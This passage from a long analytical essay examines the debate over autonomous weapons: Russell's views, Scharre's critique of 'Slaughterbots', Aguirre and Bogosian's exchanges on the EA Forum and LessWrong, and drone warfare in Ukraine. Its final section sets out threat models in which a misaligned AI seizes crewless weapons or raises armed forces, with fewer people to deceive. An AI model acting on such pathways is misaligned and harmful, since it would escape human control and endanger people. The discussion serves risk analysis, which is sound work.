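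*Human Compatible* (2019), Russell's book on the control of AI, discusses autonomous weapons in a chapter on misuse, along with surveillance and automated persuasion. The next chapter is about machines more intelligent than people. There he blames the danger on what he calls the standard model of AI, in which engineers give a machine a fixed objective and judge it by how well it achieves it. His example is King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold, including his food. The scenario in *Slaughterbots* does not involve this problem, because the attackers get the result they want.

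The remedy in the book shows why solving one problem would not necessarily solve the other. Russell wants machines that are unsure what people prefer, learn it by observing them, and therefore let people correct them or switch them off. A machine that weighed everybody's preferences, including those of its intended victims, would presumably decline to kill them, but one that served only its owner would go ahead. Even a perfect design for safe AI would not oblige a warlord to use it, as Russell acknowledges when he returns to misuse near the end of the book.

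He usually presented autonomous weapons and the control of advanced AI to the same audiences as separate topics. He did so again in the four Reith Lectures he gave for the BBC in 2021. The second was on warfare and covered much of the ground of his later essay on the ban, and the last returned to the control of advanced AI. An interview published by the Carnegie Council (2020) also covered both autonomous weapons and a lecture he had just given called "How Not to Destroy the World with AI".

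He rejected comparisons to Skynet, the malicious military computer of the Terminator films, for both autonomous weapons and advanced AI, but for different reasons. With weapons, he thought the comparison distracted people from the humans who would misuse them. With advanced AI, he rejected the idea that machines would be conscious or malicious, but he thought they might still escape human control. He thinks *Slaughterbots* is about a different problem, so his remarks on weapons alone could wrongly suggest that he dismisses this risk.

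One direct link between superintelligence risk research and the campaign against autonomous weapons is more political than technological. *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms and the Riskiest Aspects* (2021), a Future of Life Institute podcast, listed among its topics the idea that rules for autonomous weapons could set norms for AI in general. *Slaughterbots* doesn't mention this idea.

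### Paul Scharre's objections and the reply

Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, had helped write the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. He answered the film in *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, in December 2017. CNAS published the opening of his article as *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* grants that the film "works great" as propaganda but says it "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban.

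Scharre attacked four assumptions about what would happen once the drone existed, though he did not deny that engineers could build it. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), an article hostile to a ban, quotes the four in full. The film-makers assumed that governments would mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence existed, that governments could not keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could organise large coordinated attacks. Scharre judged these assumptions questionable at best and in some cases "completely fanciful".

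Russell replied in the same magazine in January 2018, writing with Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Ariel Conn, all of FLI. The blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) reproduces long extracts.

On mass production, the four pointed to the Switchblade, a small American drone that crashes into people and that factories were already producing in quantity. Unlike Scharre, they thought an attacker could easily use it against civilians. The Switchblade still needed a radio link to its operator, but the Defense Department was working on drones that could operate with intermittent contact, and in 2016 three American fighter jets had released a swarm of 103 unarmed drones. They wrote that production would increase dramatically once a single operator could send thousands of armed drones.

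Their examples show that armies wanted small lethal drones and were interested in swarms, but not that any government wanted to massacre civilians with them, which was the assumption Scharre had questioned. The film's plot doesn't require such a government, though. If armies order millions of these drones for use against soldiers, someone else might get hold of them.

Scharre called the film's portrayal of people as helpless against the drones a "farce". The American government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, fry, hack and ensnare small drones, and Scharre argued that "something as simple as chicken wire" would stop the ones in the film. Because some of the film's drones blast through walls to let the others in, Scharre suggested more than one layer of defence.

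The reply expressed doubt that anyone could soon produce cheap, effective defences covering a wide area. It cited the German bombing of Britain in 1940 and 1941. The British had every reason to find a countermeasure, yet after nine months and 40,000 bomber sorties their defences were at most 1.5 per cent effective, worse than at the start. The example is a fair warning against assuming that a defence will arrive in time, but it covers only nine months. In the summer of 1944 Germany attacked London with V-1 pilotless flying bombs, and by the end of that summer British guns and fighters were stopping most of them. This history suggests that defences against a new weapon do come, though perhaps after a great many deaths.

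Scharre thought that governments could keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists, but that nothing could stop them from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, just as nothing stops them from driving cars into crowds. He thought these crude weapons would be terrible but would not destroy a city.

Russell and his co-authors replied that they expected factory-made drones to cost less than an AK-47 rifle, and much less to use, since nobody has to train, feed or transport a soldier. They put the 2015 budget of the Islamic State group at an estimated $2 billion, "probably enough to buy millions" of such weapons on a black market, if one existed. They argued that states can already attack with thousands of tanks or aircraft, but a terrorist group can reach that scale only with autonomous weapons, so an arms race would shift power towards groups that no treaty or trade relationship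 restrains.

Both sides accepted that terrorists could improvise a few drones but could not manufacture a million. They disagreed about whether terrorists would get that many from military arsenals. Governments often lose rifles but, as far as anyone knows, have never lost a working nuclear warhead to terrorists. A hand-sized drone would be as easy to smuggle as a rifle, but an army that classed it as a weapon of mass destruction might guard it more like a warhead.

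Finally, Scharre thought a treaty would not solve the problem. It would not stop terrorists from building crude weapons, and it might not cover the drones in the film, which he described as "fairly discriminate". The last point is a good objection to any ban based on the principle of distinction, but not to the prohibition on systems that target people, which Moyes later urged on the House of Lords. That prohibition would cover the film's drones however accurately they selected targets.

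Russell and his colleagues replied that Scharre's pessimism about a ban was "inconsistent with the historical record". Robert Marks, the engineer who wrote the Mind Matters article, disagreed, citing Bashar al-Assad's use of chemical weapons in Syria despite the ban on them. Assad's case is notorious, though, partly because so few governments have done the same. The ban did not protect Syrians from their own government, but it helped prevent an open market in nerve gas, and Russell and his colleagues wanted a treaty on drones to prevent a similar market in those weapons.

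### What a massacre would cost

The 2018 reply was vague about the cost of an attack. Aguirre gave numbers in 2020, in an appeal to effective altruists. He assumed that factories could make the drones for $100 each and that half of them would kill someone, so each death would take two drones, or $200. He doubled this to cover delivery, making $400 per death. At that rate, 100,000 deaths would cost $40 million and take 200,000 drones.

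For comparison, he cited an estimate that a 100-kiloton nuclear bomb on central San Francisco would kill about 200,000 people, and he put the price of a warhead at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. An $80 million warhead that killed 200,000 people would also cost $400 a death. Most of the saving would therefore be in development, since a nuclear programme costs billions before it produces anything. At $400 a death, the $25 million that the film's executive says could kill half a city would kill 62,500 people, or half the population of a city of 125,000.

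Kyle Bogosian, who had questioned the case against autonomous weapons on the same forum, objected that such a drone could not do what Aguirre's argument required. The $100 drones then on sale could fly about 100 metres from their operator. Drones with a range of one to eight kilometres cost from several hundred to several thousand dollars, and that price did not include a weapon or the computing power to hunt for people.

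He then worked through an attack on a city, guessing that the drones would average 20 kilometres an hour among the buildings. At that speed they would take half an hour to spread out over a radius of ten kilometres. The first explosions would alert people, who could spread the warning by phone faster than the drones could fly. Most people at any moment are inside a building or a vehicle, and the rest would only have to get indoors until the drones ran out of power, probably within minutes. A city that expected such attacks could also put light covers over its pavements or keep defensive drones of its own. Bogosian also thought that hundreds of thousands of drones would be a large industrial order, beyond the reach of a terrorist group.

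Aguirre called this highly speculative. He thought it assumed that attackers would stop improving while every soft target acquired layers of protection, and he pointed out that this protection would be a heavy burden. Bogosian answered that anyone who imagines better attacks should also imagine better defences. Neither had data from a real attack, so the useful question is which assumption matters most.

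The price of the drones affects the conclusion less than their success rate does. If each drone cost $1,000 and Aguirre's other assumptions held, a death would cost $4,000 and 100,000 deaths would cost $400 million. That is ten times his figure but still well within the means of a medium-sized state. If shelter and defence also reduced the success rate from one drone in two to one in ten, each death would take ten drones, which would cost $10,000, or $20,000 with delivery. Killing 100,000 people would then take a million drones and cost $2 billion, the Islamic State's entire estimated budget in 2015.

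On those numbers, Bogosian is right about terrorists, and Aguirre could still be right about governments. In his replies, Aguirre agreed that for attacks with more than a thousand casualties, the far greater risk came from smaller states that made or bought the drones, although the film, with its anonymous killers, had suggested otherwise.

Bogosian also observed that three years after *Slaughterbots* nobody seemed to be developing such a drone in public. Aguirre referred him to the Kargu, a Turkish attack drone. Russell later cited the Kargu too, quoting a 2021 UN report that said Kargus had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. He presents this as an autonomous attack, but "remotely engaged" could equally describe a drone with a person at the controls. The Kargu is also as wide as a dinner plate and made to damage vehicles as well as kill people, so it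 is quite different from the drone in the film.

### Drone warfare in 2025 and 2026

Russia's war in Ukraine has since tested several of these predictions, though mostly with drones that people fly. CTC Sentinel (2025), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, identified the three types most relevant to terrorism: modified consumer quadcopters, "first-person view" drones and the long-range Shahed. People fly the first two remotely, and the pilot of a first-person view drone steers it into a target by watching a video feed. The Shahed has no pilot, but it ordinarily flies to a place someone chose before launch. A person has selected the target in all three cases, so none is an autonomous weapon in the campaign's sense.

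The forecast of mass production came true before the forecast of autonomy, the reverse of the order Russell and his colleagues had expected. Armies bought drones in enormous numbers while each one still needed a pilot. Seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones a year in 2022, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. An analyst quoted in Inside Unmanned Systems' *2025 Proved the Case for Drone Defense* put production of first-person-view drones at 1.5 million or more. Scharre can still defend his doubt that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, because these drones are larger and armies bought them to use against other armies.

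Small attack drones in Ukraine generally cost up to about $1,000, much closer to Bogosian's prices than to Aguirre's. The war also casts doubt on a success rate of one in two. At that rate, 1.5 million drones would kill 750,000 people, far more than the war has killed in a year by all means combined. The comparison is rough, since crews aim many drones at vehicles and equipment, and soldiers who live under drones learn to hide from them, while civilians caught by surprise would be more vulnerable, at least the first time.

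Countermeasures have worked about as well as Scharre expected, but they have also helped Russell's case. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing some 10,000 drones a month, mostly because Russian jamming cut the link to the pilot or confused the drone's navigation. A drone that needs no link avoids the first problem, so jamming gave both armies a strong reason to automate. The head of one Ukrainian company that sells automation software told *IEEE Spectrum* that the economics of war would change fundamentally once one operator could control twenty, fifty or a hundred drones. He has an interest in saying so, but Russell makes the same argument about scale.

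Defences can also be expensive. A Shahed costs an estimated $20,000 to $40,000, and the missiles that Western armies fire at it can cost millions. Inside Unmanned Systems gave the example of a defender who makes 1,000 missiles a month, each with a 95 per cent chance of a kill, and an enemy who sends 5,000 drones. The missiles would stop about 950 drones, and more than 4,000 would get through. But Ukraine has increasingly shown that it can destroy smaller drones for no more than they cost. Kunertova, in a paper for King's College London, found that Western armies still lacked a varied set of countermeasures. The 2018 reply expressed doubt that anyone would quickly find a cheap defence that covered a wide area, and that doubt still looks justified for most cities far from a front line.

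The evidence for full autonomy is much weaker. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker claimed that its Scout drone had carried out small autonomous attacks. Scharre, in *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*, noted that nobody had independently verified this, but wrote that only "a small technical step" separated existing drones from fully autonomous ones. Choussat (2026), who thinks that slaughterbots are close, still describes the Russian V2U, one of the more advanced drones at the front, as semiautonomous. Activists at the 2026 review conference spoke of only a few strikes by drones acting independently. Nine years after the film, armies have large numbers of cheap drones and some of the software, but they have not combined them as in the film's scenario, where a handful of people release thousands of machines that each find their own victims.

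The war is weaker evidence about terrorists, because states paid for most of the drones in it. The Australian Army Research Centre counted three countries with armed drones in 2010, more than 40 by 2024 and 118 today, though the last jump is so large that the counts probably use different definitions. In the comments on *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, one reader agreed that terrorists would not be the first to get autonomous swarms, but expected them to smuggle drones as they do guns once several major armies had made the parts standard and cheap. Another saw no reason why anyone would be able to buy a killer swarm on Amazon. The first reader's forecast depends on major armies making the parts standard and cheap, and those armies are the only buyers that a treaty could directly restrain.

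## The 2020 appeal to effective altruists

In *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons* (2017), Kyle Bogosian rejected the case against autonomous weapons and told readers of the Effective Altruism Forum not to spend any effort on stopping them. He was responding to news of Walsh's letter from company founders, and he had noticed FLI collecting and publishing similar views. In 2020 Aguirre, one of FLI's founders, tried to persuade the same readers that stopping the weapons was worth their effort. Bogosian disputed Aguirre's estimate of the price of a drone massacre. The discussions that followed Aguirre's appeal, on the forum and on LessWrong, presented the case against the weapons directly to people who worried mainly about superintelligence.

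### Bogosian's case for leaving the weapons alone

Bogosian drew on his service in a field artillery unit to answer the argument from dignity. An officer in the field requests fire, a fire direction centre checks the coordinates for civilians and friendly troops, and a gun crew carries out the request. He wrote that nobody in this chain stops to consider whether the killing is right, so a machine would remove no moral deliberation that soldiers now provide. The example shows that soldiers deliberate less than the argument assumes, but it is a weaker objection to the campaign's standard of meaningful human control. The officer and the fire direction centre both know what they are about to hit, and either can stop the attack, which is close to what that standard requires.

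Bogosian cared more about consequences. Critics feared that governments would go to war more often once their own soldiers were safe. He replied with a calculation in *On AI weapons*, posted as kbog (2019). If half of the people who die in war are civilians, replacing every soldier with a machine would halve the deaths in each war, and total deaths would rise only if wars became more than twice as frequent. If three-quarters of the dead are civilians, an increase of more than a third would be enough. Bogosian thought even that unlikely, because a government with a robot army would still fear for its own civilians.

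In the wars Bogosian surveyed, the civilian share of the dead ranged from 0.3 per cent in the Falklands to between 73 and 84 per cent in Kosovo. His calculation also leaves out people who die later from disease, displacement or the collapse of public services. He acknowledged that civilians may bear most of the harm once these effects are included. If they do, automation would save a smaller share of the victims, and a smaller rise in the number of wars would cancel the benefit.

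The calculation also assumes that machines would harm no more civilians than soldiers do. Bogosian argued that no army would adopt a weapon that shot its own troops, and that a machine able to tell friendly uniforms from enemy ones could also recognise civilian clothes. This argument applies only when the enemy wears uniforms. His only example of a real weapon was the Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends warships and had killed two people in accidents. He estimated that manual guns would have put 36 more sailors on four ships that suffered fatal incidents, and that about 2.5 of them would have died. A difference of about 0.5 deaths is very weak evidence, especially as two of the four incidents were collisions.

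He conceded more on escalation. Machines react faster than people and may behave badly in confused situations, so a skirmish could grow before anyone intervened. But he thought governments would find it easier to make peace afterwards, since one country can pay another for wrecked machinery but not for dead soldiers. He also thought fast reactions might discourage a surprise attack.

Bogosian's view of an AI arms race changed between the two essays. In 2017 he welcomed faster development, because AI would help with other dangers and civilian companies were competing anyway. One commenter objected that as AI gained military significance, states would find it harder to share information and coordinate its development, which might be bad for safety. Bogosian answered that secrecy about warships does not make cruise liners less safe. By 2019 he thought that an arms race in autonomous weapons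 would be costly and "would probably increase the risk of misaligned AGI". He still thought the weapons were more likely to be good than bad, but accepted that a reader could reasonably be neutral.

He also thought that military work might produce safety standards that engineers could apply elsewhere, a benefit the campaign had not considered. Armies test equipment more strictly than most civilian buyers do, and international watchdogs would scrutinise machines that kill people more closely than any others. He wanted effective altruists to help write the safety standards instead of pursuing "a foolhardy dream of banning valuable weaponry". He disclosed that he had just begun work on a research proposal for the US Army Research Office, and said that this had not affected his opinions.

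Bogosian did worry about the use of autonomous weapons within a state. A reader had complained that he discussed wars between states and ignored the possibility that a regime could use the weapons to crush all dissent at home. In the 2019 essay he called control of the weapons in a domestic power struggle a more important and more neglected issue than accidents or moral dilemmas. He pointed to Sudan, Armenia and Bolivia, where soldiers or police had recently helped bring down a leader by withdrawing their support. For the time being, he favoured a rule that autonomous weapons must reject commands to target their own country's people. The 2013 post on LessWrong had also raised the danger of domestic repression.

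### Aguirre's rehearsal argument

Aguirre (2020) published *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* on the EA Forum on 11 November 2020, and it also appeared on LessWrong. He and others at FLI had "gathered the strong impression" that parts of effective altruism doubted the importance of the issue. He wrote the essay to answer that scepticism, although he had never seen anyone write it down in detail. A reader then pointed him to Bogosian's two posts, and Bogosian soon joined the discussion.

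The subject had received little attention, and few readers of the appeal went on to write about it. About five years later, the EA Forum's *Autonomous weapon* page still listed only seven posts, two of them by Bogosian. Readers did evidently like the appeal, since forum members had given Aguirre's essay a score of 101, compared with 69 for Bogosian's second essay and 17 for his first.

Aguirre gave three reasons for concern. He began with the one he expected to matter most to this audience, that governing autonomous weapons would be a "dry-run, and precedent, for governance of AGI". The other two were that cheap antipersonnel drones could become weapons of mass destruction and that autonomous weapons of all kinds could make war more likely.

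He listed seven parallels between autonomous weapons and AGI. Competitors in both fields are tempted to race, which is dangerous for all of them. Armies and national governments will certainly be involved in autonomous weapons, and he thought that armies might become involved in AGI and that governments probably would. Developers in both fields will probably keep secrets. Both fields raise hard questions of ethics and responsibility, and unpredictability and loss of control are central to both. The danger in each comes first from the systems' incompetence and later from their competence.

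The parallel about loss of control is looser than Aguirre suggested. Aguirre feared that people would be unable to predict weapons reacting to one another or to intervene effectively, and said that this "corresponds closely to the control problem in AI". But people could lose control of such a battle simply because it moved too quickly, even if no machine resisted correction as in Bostrom's scenario. The parallel about competence is better, and it connects the campaign's early worry about stupid machines with the worry about very capable ones, which had seemed to conflict.

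Aguirre's political argument did not depend on a close technical resemblance. If countries believed that coming second in AGI would be disastrous, they would neglect safety to come first. To prevent this, rival military powers would have to cooperate on a technology they all wanted, and he thought the institutions for this were "very unlikely to arise quickly or from nowhere". Bodies that already worked on AI policy, such as the OECD, avoided military questions because agreement was easier without them, so they were getting no practice at the hardest part.

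He considered autonomous weapons the easiest place to start. AI researchers opposed an arms race in them, and avoiding one was the most popular of the principles that many leading researchers voted on at an FLI conference. The public disliked the weapons too, although the campaign had commissioned the polls he cited and he admitted that opinions could easily change. Few companies yet made money from the weapons that a treaty might ban. He suggested starting with weapons like those in *Slaughterbots*, which are easy to abuse and offer major powers "relatively little real military advantage".

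This weakens the precedent, because a state that gives up a weapon it does not much want has shown little about whether it would give up one it thinks decisive. AGI would offer enormous advantages, so the most informative precedent would be an agreement on a weapon that armies valued, but such an agreement is also the least likely to succeed. An easier treaty could still produce tested ways of checking compliance and diplomats who understand AI.

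In a related objection, Bogosian accepted that weapons might look relatively easy to agree on in 2020, but expected this to change "in proportion to their battlefield utility". He thought states would find it simpler to cooperate on civilian AI, supercomputing or internet connections. Aguirre replied that hardly anyone cared about those subjects and they did not matter to armies, so agreements on them would prove little.

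The two men also disagreed about which skill needed practice. Bogosian said he had made a similar argument about software development, in which engineers would learn to build reliable machines by building weapons, and a complete ban would sacrifice that opportunity. "We don't want to lay the groundwork for a ban on AGI," he wrote; he wanted to lay the groundwork for its safe development. Aguirre answered that governments needed practice in jointly choosing which decisions to leave to machines. He added that a ban on every autonomous weapon was unlikely, so engineers could still work on defensive and non-lethal ones.

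Bogosian could assume in 2020 that his readers did not want to ban AGI, but some of the most prominent people in the field have since changed their minds. MIRI now calls for a halt. Aguirre later wrote *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, an essay on how and why people should choose not to develop superhuman general-purpose AI. A treaty banning a class of weapons is more relevant practice for people who want to prohibit AGI than it would have been for the readers Bogosian had in mind.

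Bogosian asked whether anyone had learned anything about coordinating AGI from the landmine treaty, which technically bans a simple kind of autonomous weapon. Aguirre thought the Biological Weapons Convention was a better comparison and said that people had learned from it. But the convention is an awkward model because the Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for nearly two decades. States that agreed to limit AGI would have the same reason to worry that a rival was secretly breaking the agreement.

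### The replies on LessWrong

The argument on LessWrong was more about regulation than about weapons. Aguirre's two main critics there, whom his replies address as Ben and Oliver, were almost certainly Ben Pace and Oliver Habryka, who both helped run the forum. Both thanked him for the essay and said it helped them understand FLI's position, but they doubted that the campaign would help with AGI.

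Pace thought the first sufficiently powerful AGI might well come from people trying to do science and engineering or to sell profitable services. He put the chance at 30 per cent or more, and did not see why a treaty about warfare would be the right tool in that case. Aguirre agreed that armies and governments might play only a secondary part, in which case work on weapons would matter less as a precedent and work at bodies like the OECD would matter more. But he thought it sensible to prepare for several futures, because nobody knew which to expect.

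Aguirre's answer is reasonable but incomplete. A 30 per cent chance of a commercial AGI still allows a substantial chance of a military one, and a government that saw a company approaching AGI might take a military interest in it. But Aguirre had conceded that the value of the rehearsal depends on who builds AGI, and his essay had not made that dependence clear.

Pace also doubted that anyone could write a useful rule. He argued that keeping a human in the loop would change little if that person sat in an office and pressed "confirm" every time without understanding the software's choices. He compared the line between autonomous and other weapons to the line between social media feeds that show fake news and feeds that don't. He thought campaigners should have a workable proposal before they start.

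Aguirre accepted that a ban on fake news would fail, but he did not think a hard problem was therefore hopeless. In his experience, when experts with very different views met to discuss what might be done about the weapons, they produced "all sorts of good ideas". He could also have said that the campaign shared Pace's worry about button-pressing. Pace's objection is a fair criticism of a weak treaty that requires only a person somewhere in the process, but not of the rules Moyes proposed.

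Pace's third concern was goodwill. He expected a weapons treaty to use up the willingness of countries and companies to accept global rules, without improving either the military use of machine learning or the development of AGI. He later explained that he meant goodwill between regulators and the people they regulate. If AI companies had to obey a pointless and costly rule about military systems, they would expect more such rules and resist the next one.

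Aguirre saw no reason to think the supply of goodwill was fixed. His intuition was that each international agreement makes the next one easier by setting a precedent and creating mechanisms that others can use. He admitted that he might be wrong and that treaties might resemble ordinary lawmaking, where a party has limited political capital. He said that a sensible treaty on powerful AI was clearly more important than one on weapons, if he had to choose between them.

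Neither man offered evidence, and both mechanisms are plausible, but Pace's works only if the treaty burdens companies. A treaty on autonomous weapons mainly restricts armies, so a company that makes chatbots or translation software would have little reason to resent it.

Habryka's criticism went further, because he thought most regulation does more harm than good. He accused FLI of lobbying for new rules without saying where they should stop or when they would backfire. He disliked its "viral campaigns with satirical videos" and said its writing was almost indistinguishable from that of the environmental movement, which in his view had done great damage. Because the same people were involved in both AI safety and the weapons campaign, he thought governments and companies would be less willing to trust them on alignment if they acted untrustworthily on weapons. He drew the opposite lesson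 from Aguirre's test case, because failing it in public could hurt the people involved.

Aguirre replied that the absence of a law is also a policy. The American armed forces would have some policy on autonomous weapons either way, and certain choices, such as giving up weapons of mass destruction, make much less sense for one country without an international agreement. He also thought Habryka had chosen the wrong comparisons for the proposal, and that better ones were the Biological Weapons Convention and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which in his view had made the world more stable and left the biotechnology and space industries healthy. The worst outcomes without such rules could be catastrophic, while the harm from well-designed rules seemed mild at worst.

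Habryka was unconvinced about the Outer Space Treaty. He had looked into it for FHI a few years earlier, and the legal experts he spoke to had thought it so ambiguous that it would not last. He also believed it obstructed private industry on asteroids and the moon. Another participant defended the treaty as a remarkable achievement for 1967 and blamed later governments for failing to update it. Habryka answered that laws predictably go out of date and that the people who write them should take responsibility for that.

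Most of this disagreement is about regulation in general, and the case of autonomous weapons could not have settled it. Habryka's point about trust does have a practical use, though, because FLI asked the public to believe it about both drones and AGI. An exaggeration about drones could make people doubt its warnings about AGI, and Scharre had already accused *Slaughterbots* of exaggerating. A LessWrong member had raised a similar worry in 2013, when warning against adopting another unconventional cause.

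Some people had told Aguirre that if they opposed autonomous weapons, they would antagonise the US government and lose influence on other subjects. He called this "terribly misguided". He argued that neither the government nor the armed forces had a single view, and that limits on the weapons would serve American security.

One alignment researcher found the essay fairly persuasive but said it would not affect their own work, because autonomous weapons made no particular topic in technical safety more relevant. Aguirre suggested studying systems that must be predictable to their owners but not to their enemies. Another commenter replied that alignment researchers should not expect to work in an adversarial setting unless "things are already far past having been lost". Because weapons designers assume an enemy from the start, even readers who agreed with Aguirre about policy could see little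 overlap in the technical work.

### What a small rise in the risk of war would cost

Aguirre's third reason for concern was war. He estimated that a large nuclear war would kill between 1 and 7 billion people in the first year, and that the chance of one between major powers over the next few decades was between 0.5 and 20 per cent. He calculated that if autonomous weapons raised that chance by a tenth of its value, they would add between 500,000 and 150 million expected deaths.

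He then compared this cost with the soldiers whom machines would save. Suppose that a war fought by humans would kill N soldiers, and that there is a probability Pn that it leads to a nuclear war that kills M people. If machines fought instead, the N soldiers would live, but the probability of nuclear war would be Py. The expected deaths are then:

- with human soldiers, N + Pn × M
- with machines, Py × M

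Subtracting the first from the second gives the net change in deaths from using machines. If d is the rise in probability, Py − Pn, the change is dM − N. Aguirre's essay instead gives (Py − Pn)(M − N), which does not follow from its own terms. This expands to dM − dN, which counts only a tiny fraction of the soldiers the machines save. By that formula, any rise in the risk of nuclear war, however small, means the weapons cause more deaths than they prevent.

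With the correct formula, the two effects balance when d = N/M. If machines save 20,000 soldiers and a nuclear war would kill 2 billion people, the break-even point is a rise of 0.00001, or 0.001 percentage points, in the chance of nuclear war. Any larger rise causes more expected deaths than the machines prevent. For a rise of one in a million, Aguirre's expression gives about 2,000 extra deaths, while the correct formula gives 18,000 fewer deaths overall. The mistake does not overturn his conclusion, because a rise of 0.001 percentage points is still extremely small.

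Bogosian thought that the weapons could save far more people than that. He wrote that about 87,000 people a year were dying in conflicts involving states, so if automation prevented a quarter of those deaths, it would save about 650,000 lives over thirty years. On the same assumption about nuclear war, the break-even point rises to 0.0325 percentage points over the thirty years, or about one chance in 3,000. If the risk of nuclear war in that period were 10 per cent without the weapons, they would do more harm than good once they raised it above 10.0325 per cent, a difference too small for any forecaster to detect.

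Bogosian's total also exceeds the bottom of Aguirre's range. If the chance of nuclear war is only 0.5 per cent and the war would kill 1 billion people, raising that chance by a tenth adds 500,000 expected deaths, and the weapons do slightly more good than harm. With the middling values Bogosian himself suggested, 10 per cent and 4 billion deaths, the same rise adds 40 million. He conceded that the risk of escalation to nuclear war now seemed to him much more important than some of the weapons' direct effects, but still considered a rise of a tenth too pessimistic.

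The result therefore depends on the assumption that autonomy raises the probability of war. If Bogosian is right that losing machines causes less anger than losing soldiers, d could be negative, and a fall of 0.0325 percentage points in the probability of war would save another 650,000 people. Because M is so large, a small change in the estimated risk of escalation, in either direction, changes the result by a huge number of lives. The calculation shows that the effect on nuclear war matters more than the soldiers saved, but not whether that effect is good or bad.

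Aguirre expected a rise because governments would use force more readily with weapons that were cheap and hard to trace and that put none of their own soldiers at risk. He thought the United States had already done so with piloted drones. The weapons might also interact too fast for anyone to stop a clash. Bogosian asked how the same weapons could seem safe to their users and still create a danger of escalation. He also suggested that immediate retaliation would be less likely if nobody knew who had attacked. The first objection is easy to answer, since governments can misjudge a risk, but the second is harder to dismiss.

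Several people not committed to a ban agree with Aguirre about the direction. He quoted Scharre's doctoral dissertation, which concluded that fully autonomous weapons, if widely deployed, were "likely to undermine stability because of the risk of unintended lethal engagements". The Future of Life Institute's *10 reasons why autonomous weapons must be stopped* cites a warning from the US National Security Commission on AI, which expected AI to speed up warfare and leave less time "for de-escalatory measures". In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues worried that wars would become more frequent and the world less stable even if the weapons killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do. These are informed judgements, since nobody has yet observed two autonomous armies in a crisis. They suggest a rise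 is more likely than a fall, but they do not show how large it would be.

The calculation also compares machines only with soldiers and leaves out piloted drones, which a treaty would still allow. Bogosian had noted in 2017 that a government could protect its troops with remotely piloted vehicles if states banned autonomous ones. Aguirre similarly wrote in a footnote that piloted microdrones would give the United States most of the advantages of autonomous ones. Piloted drones would also save many of the N soldiers, and would make a government almost as willing to start a fight. Autonomy mainly adds speed, scale and independence from a radio link, so the relevant d is the extra risk from those features. That risk may be smaller than the one Aguirre had in mind, but autonomy would also save fewer than N lives.

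Besides a convincing value for d, an effective altruist deciding where to give money needs to know how likely a donation is to help produce a treaty and how much the treaty would reduce the risk. Aguirre called the issue tractable and neglected but did not estimate either quantity. Bogosian asked him at least to compare the campaign with work on other new military technology, such as hypersonic missiles and AI-enabled cyber weapons. Aguirre replied that other technologies also deserved more attention, which was true but did not help anyone rank them.

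### The precedent six years later

Others at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) also saw autonomous weapons as practice for governing more advanced AI. In a podcast interview with Scharre, FLI had explored whether rules for the weapons were a "possibly critical first step" towards international cooperation on AI. By the end of 2026 states had still not agreed on such rules, so nobody can yet say whether the precedent Aguirre hoped for would help with AGI.

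The failure supports Bogosian's prediction that agreement would become harder as the weapons became more useful. Aguirre had called autonomous weapons the easiest opportunity for a "win" among military powers, partly because no strong interest groups were pushing for them. Since then, armies have seen in Ukraine how useful cheap drones are. In a conference presentation of their paper, Simmons-Edler and colleagues said there were already too many autonomous weapons, and that the weapons were "too useful to get ban buy-in". They thought successful bans usually cover weapons that are both inhumane and not very effective. Instead of a ban, they proposed limits on use, development and autonomy.

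If that account of past bans is right, it also weakens the precedent, because a treaty on ineffective weapons would be a poor guide to AGI, which nobody expects to be ineffective. States have so far refused a binding treaty on useful weapons.

After the deadlock in Geneva, anyone designing a treaty on AGI would be wise to avoid a forum that works by consensus. That lesson is useful, but Aguirre had hoped for institutions that others could build on.

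Governments have reached agreements on civilian AI without first reaching one on weapons. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 exempts military systems. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on its governance, both limited to non-military matters. These decisions support Aguirre's complaint that AI institutions avoid military questions. They count against the stronger claim that governments need practice with weapons first, at least for the modest rules they have adopted so far. Aguirre thought that practice essential for a binding treaty on AGI, which does not yet exist.

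Pace's doubt about the origin of AGI also looks more justified now than it did in 2020. The most capable AI systems since then have come from companies that sell services to businesses and the public, as he suggested they might. Aguirre had accepted that weapons treaties would matter less in that case. Governments may still become more involved as the systems improve, however.

The fears about goodwill and trust have been tested less. There is no treaty for companies to resent, and no obvious sign that FLI's campaign against the weapons has made people less willing to listen to alignment researchers. In a later comment, Aguirre argued that recent steps in AI governance "did not 'just happen'", and credited much of this progress to a huge effort by the extended AI safety community. He took this as a reason to think a concerted attempt to govern AI might succeed. It is also evidence that people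 could make progress on AI policy by working on it directly, without first securing a treaty on weapons.

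## Whether armed autonomous systems make loss of control worse

Aguirre's precedent argument was about what governments might learn from a weapons treaty. A more direct question is whether armies with many autonomous weapons would make humanity more likely to lose control of an advanced AI, or make the loss harder to reverse. The campaign's case never depended on the answer. People who worried mainly about superintelligence tended to think that such an AI would not need the weapons.

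Several writers have nevertheless proposed four ways that autonomous weapons could make loss of control worse. A misaligned AI might take over weapons that need no human crew. Military competition might cut safety work short. Opposing machines might fight too fast for people to intervene. Or an AI that sought power might build or seize armed forces. Nobody has yet seen an AI seize or raise an army, so much of the case rests on analogy and assumptions about what the AI could do.

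### Weapons without crews

An AI that broke into an army's computers in 1990 could have issued false orders, but soldiers would still have had to carry them out. According to the 2013 post on LessWrong, a tyrant with a drone army need not fear mutiny. The same is true of a misaligned AI that gives the orders. When an army replaces soldiers with machines, the AI has fewer people to deceive, bribe or defeat.

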